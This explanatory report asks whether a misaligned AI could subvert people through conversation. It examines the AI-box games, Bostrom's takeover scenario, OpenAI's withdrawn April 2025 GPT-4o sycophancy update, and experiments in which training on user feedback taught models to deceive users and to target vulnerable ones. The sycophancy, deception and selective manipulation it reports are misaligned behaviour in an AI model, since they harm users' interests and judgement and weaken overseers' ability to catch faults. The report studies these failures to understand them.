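# Could a misaligned AI subvert people through ordinary conversation? The GPT-4o sycophancy episode and the wider evidence

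## What influence through conversation would have to achieve

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). People use it to fix code, and they also ask it about their marriages, symptoms and savings. AI safety researchers have long worried about systems whose aims differ from those of the people who built them. Much of that worry is that such a system might break into servers, copy itself or steal money. But a chatbot with this many users might not need to hack anything if it could persuade people to do what it wanted.

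The answer depends on fairly mundane facts about how chatbots come to behave as they do and how people respond to them.

### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers adjust those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The network learns grammar and facts, and also a lot about how people argue, comfort, sell and lie, because all of that helps it predict human writing. At this stage it can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant; for example, it may respond to a question with more questions.

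Next, in fine-tuning, developers train the network on examples of the answers they want until it reliably replies like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called a reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For an arithmetic problem, a program can compute the score by checking the result. Advice often can't be checked this way, so the score has to come from somebody's judgement. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, or ordinary users give feedback by pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Since no company can hire people to read every answer, developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict these judgements.

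A misaligned system is one whose behaviour serves aims that its developers and users did not intend. The term covers both a system that schemes towards some end and one that has merely learned a bad habit from the scores used to train it. Unintended behaviour arises when what developers score differs from what they want. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to open a restaurant. It could reply that the rent will use up his profit, or that the plan is bold and he should trust himself. If raters pick the second reply a little more often, training makes the chatbot more likely to encourage him and everybody else with a plan, even though nobody at the company wrote a rule in favour of flattery.

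### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion is any communication that changes what a person believes or does, including both a pharmacist's warning and a con man's story. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes kinds of persuasion by their effect on the listener's reasoning. Rational persuasion openly offers facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, without hiding its purpose, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and nudging, which changes how choices are laid out, fall outside these categories.

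A woman might ask a chatbot whether to move her pension into a particular fund. If it sets out the fees and past returns, she can still disagree. It may instead get her to make the same transfer through pressure and flattery, by telling her that the chance closes tonight and that people as sharp as she is never hesitate.

The DeepMind definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, which is awkward because it is hard to say whether a chatbot does anything deliberately. What matters for the woman with the pension is whether the influence worked by getting round her judgement, not whether it was deliberate, and training can produce influence of that kind without any plan. In what follows, manipulation therefore means persuasion that works by getting round or weakening a person's reasoning, whether or not anything intended it.

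Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms. Trying to bypass someone's reasoning is a harm in itself, even when it fails, because it disregards that person's right to decide for themselves. A further harm arises only if the attempt works and the resulting belief or choice damages the person's interests. They therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how far people change after talking to it. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Their efficacy measure is limited because it counts any change of belief or behaviour, including change that came from good arguments.

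Sycophancy is a narrower term that means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Calling a dull limerick charming is a harmless example. Sycophancy starts to become manipulation when praise takes the place of reasons, as in the restaurant example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

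### Five conditions

For conversation to bring a misaligned system real influence, five things have to be true together:

1. The system pushes in some direction. Its answers lean one way often enough to matter.
2. Talk moves people, so that some of those who hear the answers change their minds.
3. The change lasts, or later conversations renew it.
4. People act on it, in ways that matter beyond the chat window.
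5. Nobody notices and corrects the problem in time.

The following sections test each of these against the evidence. A striking result on one is often mistaken for a result on all five. For example, an experiment may show a large shift in opinion ten minutes after a chat without showing whether the shift lasts a week or changes what anyone does.

The five conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities won't give the chance that all of them hold. If they were independent and each had an even chance, all five would hold about 3% of the time, which makes the chain look fragile. Some of the links between conditions lower the chance that all five hold. A system that pushes hard will move more people but will also be easier to catch, while one that pushes faintly may escape notice for months but achieve little with any one person. Other links raise that chance, because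 a user who has grown attached to a chatbot is both easier to influence again and less likely to report that anything is wrong. Much of the disagreement about the conversational route is over which of these effects is stronger.

Scale matters too. If one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users did something consequential because the chatbot had urged it, that would be 12,000 people a week. But 12,000 unrelated actions would not add up to influence for anyone. Sycophancy has this weakness as a way to gain power, because it pushes each user further in the direction they were already going, although it might lead all of them to favor the chatbot itself.

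Influencing a few people who control a budget, a hospital ward or a company's software may matter more than influencing many who control none of these. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, so its users include people with that kind of control.

### Where the push comes from

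Three different things can make a chatbot's answers lean.

Influence is goal-directed when a system exerts it because the result serves one of the system's aims. For example, a model due for replacement might persuade its users to protest because their protest would keep it running. Most people picture this kind of influence when they hear of a manipulative AI. It is also the hardest kind to establish, because one has to show that the system influenced people in order to get that result.

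Unplanned influence is a by-product of how developers trained or selected the system. A company that keeps whichever version of a model people return to most (engagement optimisation) may end up with one that makes people dependent, even though neither the company nor the model was aiming at dependence. In principle, an experiment can distinguish this from goal-directed influence by blocking the system's usual means of influencing people. A system with a goal would look for another way to the same result, while one acting out of habit would either carry on as before or stop. Few people are in a position to run that experiment on a commercial product with real users.

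Finally, a human owner or attacker can direct the influence. A government might instruct a chatbot to favour its policies, or a fraudster might use one to befriend pensioners. The system may be doing what its operator intends, in which case the problem is the operator. These cases are still relevant to misaligned systems because they show how conversation can affect people, but they cannot show that a system would try to influence people without being instructed to.

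In the DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a model for at least five exchanges. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the covert goal without the techniques and instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side, so comparing it with the chat groups isolates the effect of the conversation. Comparing the two chat conditions shows whether a model uses manipulative techniques when nobody has asked for them. In both, however, the goal came from people. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether conversation influences people and which methods a model chooses, but not about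 whether a chatbot would acquire a covert goal in the first place.

### The AI box and *Superintelligence*

The idea that an AI might gain power by persuading people is older than chatbots that could try it. Around 2002, people who discussed the risks of advanced AI often proposed keeping such a system in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, replied that a mind well beyond the human level would persuade somebody to let it out. He offered a game to people who could not imagine being persuaded. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20.

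Both let Yudkowsky out, as he recounted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). He played three more games after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and won one and lost two, for a total of three wins in five. He then stopped, partly because he disliked what losing did to him. He has disclosed nothing about his method except that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

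The wins do establish the modest point that being unable to think of a winning argument is weak evidence that none exists. Before the game, McFadzean said he could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to make him open the box, but a human then talked him into opening it.

Beyond that, the games show very little, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games are too few to give a rate. The players volunteered, and Yudkowsky thought the last three were more curious than convinced, so it is impossible to tell whether he lost twice because of the higher stakes, the different opponents or bad luck. Most importantly, under the rules, neither side may reveal what was said unless both agree, so nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper yielded to an argument, to fatigue or to a wish to see the point about AI risk made well. Yudkowsky wanted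 to stop onlookers from reading the log and deciding that they would have held out. Other enthusiasts have played a few dozen games since, mostly without publishing the logs. One of them, Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found the original rules inadequate and wrote his own.

Those rules, which Yudkowsky drew up after the second game, also give the AI player most of what a real system would have to achieve by itself. The AI player starts with an assigned goal. One decision ends the game, so the gatekeeper's change of mind need not last beyond that evening. The gatekeeper has sole power over the release and may not consult anyone, and if he asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. Of the five conditions, the game tests only whether talk can move a person. Even there, it differs from ordinary chatbot use in ways that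 made persuasion both easier and harder. The gatekeeper knew that no real AI would go free if he gave in, and in the first two games giving in cost him only $10 or $20, although the stakes in the later three were far higher. But he also knew that he faced an opponent and had resolved to resist, whereas most people open a chatbot to get help.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed social manipulation and hacking among the six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, which summarises the chapter, the AI would use manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, manipulation and hacking are partly interchangeable. A confined system might persuade its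 gatekeepers to give it an internet connection or break out through a security flaw, and later it might seize machines directly or recruit people to act for it. Meanwhile, it would pretend to be docile to avoid being noticed.

Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and experiments on present-day chatbots can reveal little about a persuader that capable. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets a far lower requirement. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in the reading-group guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted an earlier step in the argument, that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small gain in brainpower gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had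 brought no such dominance, and asked whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. The objection is especially strong for conversation, because the outcome also depends on the listener, and a cleverer speaker does not make the listener any more willing to act.

Bostrom also expected an early AI to be strong in mathematics and programming and to gain social skills later by improving itself. Chatbots instead could hold a fluent, sympathetic conversation before they could do much else reliably. Their makers connected them to the public from the start, so there was no gatekeeper to persuade.

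## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: how it was trained, released and withdrawn

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT by default. It finished the next day, but by Tuesday 29 April it was removing the new version because it flattered people. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI posted that Tuesday. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a later New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs.

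These accounts agree on the order of events. They differ on whether anybody at OpenAI had identified the sycophancy before the launch.

### The versions before April

GPT-4o was a series of models under one name. OpenAI put the first into ChatGPT in May 2024 and then released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each version replaced the last, so ChatGPT's manner could change from one day to the next.

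Nick Turley, who oversaw the April update, had come to OpenAI from Dropbox and Instacart and wanted to know how much people used the product. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Turley recalled that this was controversial because colleagues used to judging research demonstrations did not see why usage mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

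On 27 March 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that its staff called GG. Its *Model Release Notes* advertised the version as better at coding and "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". That same month Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. On 22 April, before the next update had reached anyone outside testing, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that GG had made the chatbot too fawning.

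### What changed in training

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals. It says these cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which answers score highest when the signals disagree.

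The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included fresher data, better use of memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations with the same person) and better use of user feedback, for which OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI judged that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not describe what that signal measured.

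A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but it records how the user felt on reading the answer. A man who has just learned that the rent will bankrupt his restaurant may press thumbs-down, and nobody returns a year later to correct the rating. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger's restaurant plan has less at stake. In remarks about preference training in general, quoted by Interconnects, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially when that person is the user.

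Some invented numbers show how a change in weights can alter what a model learns. Suppose that the scoring has only two parts, quality and user approval, and that the model can answer the restaurant owner in two ways. The candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on quality and 0.8 on approval. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight and quality carries the rest, then:

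- candid answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.8 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

The two totals are equal when 0.2 = 0.5*w*, so *w* = 0.4. The flattering answer earns more reward than the candid one only when *w* is above 40%.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.66 | candid |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.68 | neither |
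| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | flattering |

The users and the two answers are the same in every row. Users liked flattery throughout, and the quality score offset that preference until its share of the weight became too small.

In the same example, changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose approval's share starts at 34%, and two changes each raise it by four points. An engineer who tests either change alone, with approval at 38%, finds that the model still learns candour. With both changes in place, approval's share is 42% and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.684 to 0.674. That margin would be hard to see in any single answer, but training applies it across a huge number of them, always in the same direction.

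Real training is messier than this. A model can produce any degree of flattery, not just two fixed replies, and OpenAI has never published its weights. It also called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams at the company examined the update's ingredients and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. Controlled experiments on user feedback can separate causes that this kind of retrospective cannot. OpenAI said only that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

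GG also complicates the simplest explanation, that the new signal started the problem. It cannot have done so, because people were complaining of flattery in March and April, before the update that added it. OpenAI wrote that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift". A possible earlier cause, also based on user feedback, appears in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. People involved in the training told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. It is also unclear how new the use of the thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on this data in the same way before, given that the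 company had collected it for years. Yet in its first post, OpenAI had described teaching its models with such feedback as a normal practice.

### The checks before release

The engineers made many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI then had four kinds of checks that might have stopped a sycophantic version.

OpenAI's pre-release testing began with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts and score the answers. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the update did well on them. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. A model can solve equations correctly and still flatter its users, so good mathematics scores did not rule out the problem. OpenAI was researching mirroring (copying a user's manner) and emotional reliance, but had not made this work part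 of the release process.

OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is hard to excuse, because its Model Spec already had a section against it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model was misaligned in the sense used in this report, though there is no sign that it planned anything. About a week later, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Such tests also need a pass mark, and GG, the version already in use, would have been a poor baseline.

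The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Neither check covered an ordinary user who asks about a business plan and gets too much encouragement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that on 15 April, ten days before the update reached everyone, OpenAI had also removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment. A test for mass manipulation might well have missed the problem anyway, because sycophancy pushes different users in different directions.

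The few candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety then went into A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test produced the most persuasive numbers but was the weakest check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The developers had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so one would expect it to score well whether its answers had become better or merely more pleasing. If anything, a sycophantic model should score higher on such a test than an honest one. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

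OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH by talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". According to one member, the team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. It acknowledged that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. It also said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. But OpenAI's account suggests that the company missed the problem, while the newspaper's suggests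 that the right people identified it as sycophancy and were overruled. The newspaper's account is probably nearer the truth, because it rests on three employees with no obvious reason to agree on a false detail, and OpenAI had an interest in the milder version.

OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. With hindsight, that is right. It is harder to say how bad the decision was at the time, because OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine. A company that halted every launch on a hunch would release very little. But this hunch deserved more weight than usual, because it concerned the quality that the evaluations and A/B tests could not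 measure.

### Four days in general use

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". In the release notes, the company mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

People began posting screenshots almost at once. One Reddit user proposed a business selling, literally, "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and said "you're not selling poop. You're selling a feeling". The user reported that ChatGPT had also recommended investing $30,000 in it.

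In a second, more alarming exchange, a user who comments on AI on X told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family because the family was making radio signals come through the walls. The chatbot thanked the user for their trust and said "good for you". VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes it as adding, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A psychiatrist would recognise the user's message as describing a likely psychotic episode in somebody who had just given up treatment.

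Another user asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. According to To Vima, GPT-4o replied that he "might actually be closer to that than you realize".

All three users were probably baiting the chatbot. They knew, or at least suspected, that an honest answer would be no, and posted what they got because it was absurd. The screenshots therefore show that HH would endorse absurd ideas, including dangerous ones in the medication exchange, but not how often this happened to people who were asking sincerely. OpenAI has published no figure for that. In a more ordinary use, Goldman, a technology reporter, asked for comments on an outline and read that her material was "absolutely pivotal". She says she enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI said that, besides flattering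 users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided that HH was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This was the quickest fix available because it required no retraining. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the old and new wording, which a hacker had extracted. OpenAI had previously instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and now instructed it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

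Training had built the sycophancy into the model's weights, though for a day or so the old phrase in the system prompt looked like the whole explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers told Willison that it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction can discourage a trained behaviour without removing it, as the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out that week in remarks reported by The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

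On Monday 28 April OpenAI therefore began to restore GG in full, while the teams that worked on ChatGPT gathered in a makeshift war room in San Francisco. The switch took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company could reverse the update for everybody with a single decision, just as it had released it to everybody over about two days.

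### Why people noticed

HH's failure was public and hard to miss. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group focused on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to be more skilful sycophants and harder to catch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) quoted him.

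The crudeness of the flattery only partly explains the backlash. People in the A/B test had used the same model and liked it, but each of them saw only the praise addressed to them and could not know that the model was praising everybody else too. Once people could compare screenshots, the compliments lost their value. Someone told that they had brilliant instincts could see that the model had also told a man with a plan for a "soggy cereal cafe" that his idea had potential.

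The change was also sudden, so people who used ChatGPT every day could compare Saturday's answers with Thursday's. GG had arrived less abruptly, at the end of what Ethan Mollick, in *Personality and Persuasion* (One Useful Thing), called a "steady trend" towards sycophancy. It drew complaints too, but OpenAI did not withdraw it. A company that moved from GG to HH in ten small steps might have provoked no outcry.

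The people who objected were in a good position to be heard. They included Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in November 2023, and Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face. Users who took the flattery at face value had no reason to complain, and OpenAI was not looking for them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

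The fifth condition is that nobody notices and corrects the problem in time. HH clearly fails it, since OpenAI removed the model within days. But OpenAI did so because users recognised the flattery, after every check inside the company had either missed the fault or been overruled. Users may be less likely to notice a problem with a model whose praise is plausible or whose bad advice differs from one person to the next. Adler warned Goldman that training might make less obvious sycophancy more likely, because a developer who tries to teach a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious".

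### The version that OpenAI restored

Late on 27 April, Altman wrote that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". HH was the latest update and GG was the one before it, so by his account OpenAI replaced one sycophantic model with another when it withdrew HH and restored GG. In its post two days later, OpenAI said that people were now using a version "with more balanced behavior". That may be true compared with HH, but OpenAI did not indicate that the restored version had the same fault.

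Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI stopped at GG because going back further would have lost the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company did adjust the restored model's system prompt, according to its later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the safety testing of GPT-4o's successor. The card adds that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in training.

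GG then remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than three months later. The release notes list one change to GPT-4o in that time, a 12 May update to when it should call the image generator. OpenAI may have made smaller changes without listing them, since it admitted in May that its notes had given too little detail. But it announced no new training to make the default model less flattering.

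The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default was much less sycophantic. It scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. So a chatbot can be friendly without being as sycophantic as GPT-4o was. However, these figures come from OpenAI's own graders, and a model trained against a sycophancy score might learn to avoid only what that score detects, as Adler worried. OpenAI also did not publish a score for HH, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy the rollback removed.

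HH was in general use for about four days. GG was the default for roughly a month before that and for more than three months afterward, so HH cannot have caused most of the harm to users that reporters and lawyers have traced to 2025. HH is better known and better documented, but GG may have been more consequential. GPT-4o stayed available to paying customers until February 2026, when OpenAI retired it despite protests from its admirers.

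### What OpenAI promised

In its two posts OpenAI undertook to change how it trains and releases models. The main commitments were these:

- to treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- to add sycophancy tests to the release process
- to give more weight to spot checks by expert testers, and to try an "alpha" phase in which volunteers use a model before release
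- to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily
- to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first would have mattered most in April, because it gives testers like those in Model Behavior a recognised power to stop a release. But it works only if someone uses that power to block a version that customers like, which OpenAI had failed to do.

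OpenAI appears to have kept some of these promises. It built and published the sycophancy measurements for GPT-5. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because of a rise in flagged content. The fault was different, but this time OpenAI's own automated monitoring detected the problem. It is harder to establish whether the company kept the rest of its promises. A Georgetown Law brief observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also asked who had authorised the release of HH, which neither post disclosed.

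The promise about long-term satisfaction addresses one real fault of the thumbs signal, which captures a reaction within seconds of reading. But satisfaction over months is hard to measure directly, and the obvious substitute is whether people come back, a measure on which HH had done well. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent. It also said it still paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. However, people also return to a chatbot that tells them they are right, and a count of visits doesn't show why they came back.

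Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show what Model Behavior told its colleagues about HH and who decided to release it anyway.

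## How training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate

OpenAI partly blamed HH's sycophancy on a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model can earn the same higher rating by giving a better answer or by influencing the user to rate a worse one generously.

### What the score rewards

Call the user's message *x* and the model's answer *y*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the rating the user gives. A developer who trains for approval is looking for the policy π, meaning the model's way of choosing answers, that makes the average rating as high as possible:

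maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from π(*y* | *x*)

E is the average over users' messages and the model's answers. *r* depends partly on the reader's state when he rates the answer (what he believes, how he feels and whether he has noticed a mistake), although the notation makes it look like a fixed property of the answer, such as its length. The answer helps to determine that state, so a model could raise *r* by manipulating the reader. For example, it could get a thumbs-up from the restaurant owner by finding him cheaper premises, or by making him feel so pleased with himself that he doesn't ask about the rent.

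Methods for aligning AI usually assume that people's preferences stay fixed. The theoretical paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more generally that when a system can change those preferences, these methods may implicitly reward it for influencing people in ways they do not want.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this version of the objective, which has an exact solution:

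π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Here π₀ is the model before this training, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting the mistake. Agreement rises to 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 2 and 83% with β at 3. If correcting scored the extra point instead, a β of 1 would cut agreement to 8%. The optimisation amplifies whichever behaviour the scores favour, flattery or correction, as long as the model already produces some of it.

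### An experiment with simulated users

The year before HH, an experiment showed that this pressure can take a model well beyond flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and gave it four jobs in which a harmful or dishonest answer could please the user:

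- As a therapist, it talked to people who strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal.
- As a booking assistant, it tried to buy tickets with a tool that returned an error, which the user could not see.
- As an adviser, it heard from people who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and whose later experience affected their ratings.
- On political questions, it could infer a user's opinions from the way he asked.

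Other language models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings and any further replies. In each round, the model being trained held conversations of one or two exchanges. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. They then trained the model to favor the thumbs-up answers over the thumbs-down ones using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

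Before training, the model mostly behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in every setting, and this behaviour became more extreme as training went on. As a therapist, it encouraged violence and drug use, sometimes with practical tips. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in the current weather. As an adviser, it left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. On politics, where it was already sycophantic before training, it came to agree with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful, so the result is not specific to Llama.

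In these runs every user would reward a bad answer, which is unrealistic for people talking to a therapist. The researchers therefore split the therapist's users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other group rewarded sound advice, and their notes implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. The result held when the notes didn't mention gullibility, presumably because the model could use other differences between the groups.

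Training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate even a small minority of users. Suppose that each of 100 users gives +1 to the kind of answer he likes and −1 to the other kind, and that two of them like harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice scores 98 − 2 = 96. A model that gives everyone harmful encouragement scores −96. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the answers it likes scores 100. The last four points are available only to a model that treats the two vulnerable users differently, and training keeps adjusting the model as long as its score can improve.

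A model like this would be much harder to catch than HH, whose flattery people recognised by comparing screenshots. Of every 100 users, 98 would see nothing wrong with their own answers and might reasonably doubt the other two. Two percent of ChatGPT's current weekly users would be 24 million people, though nobody knows what share of users would reward harmful advice.

### Safety data and filters

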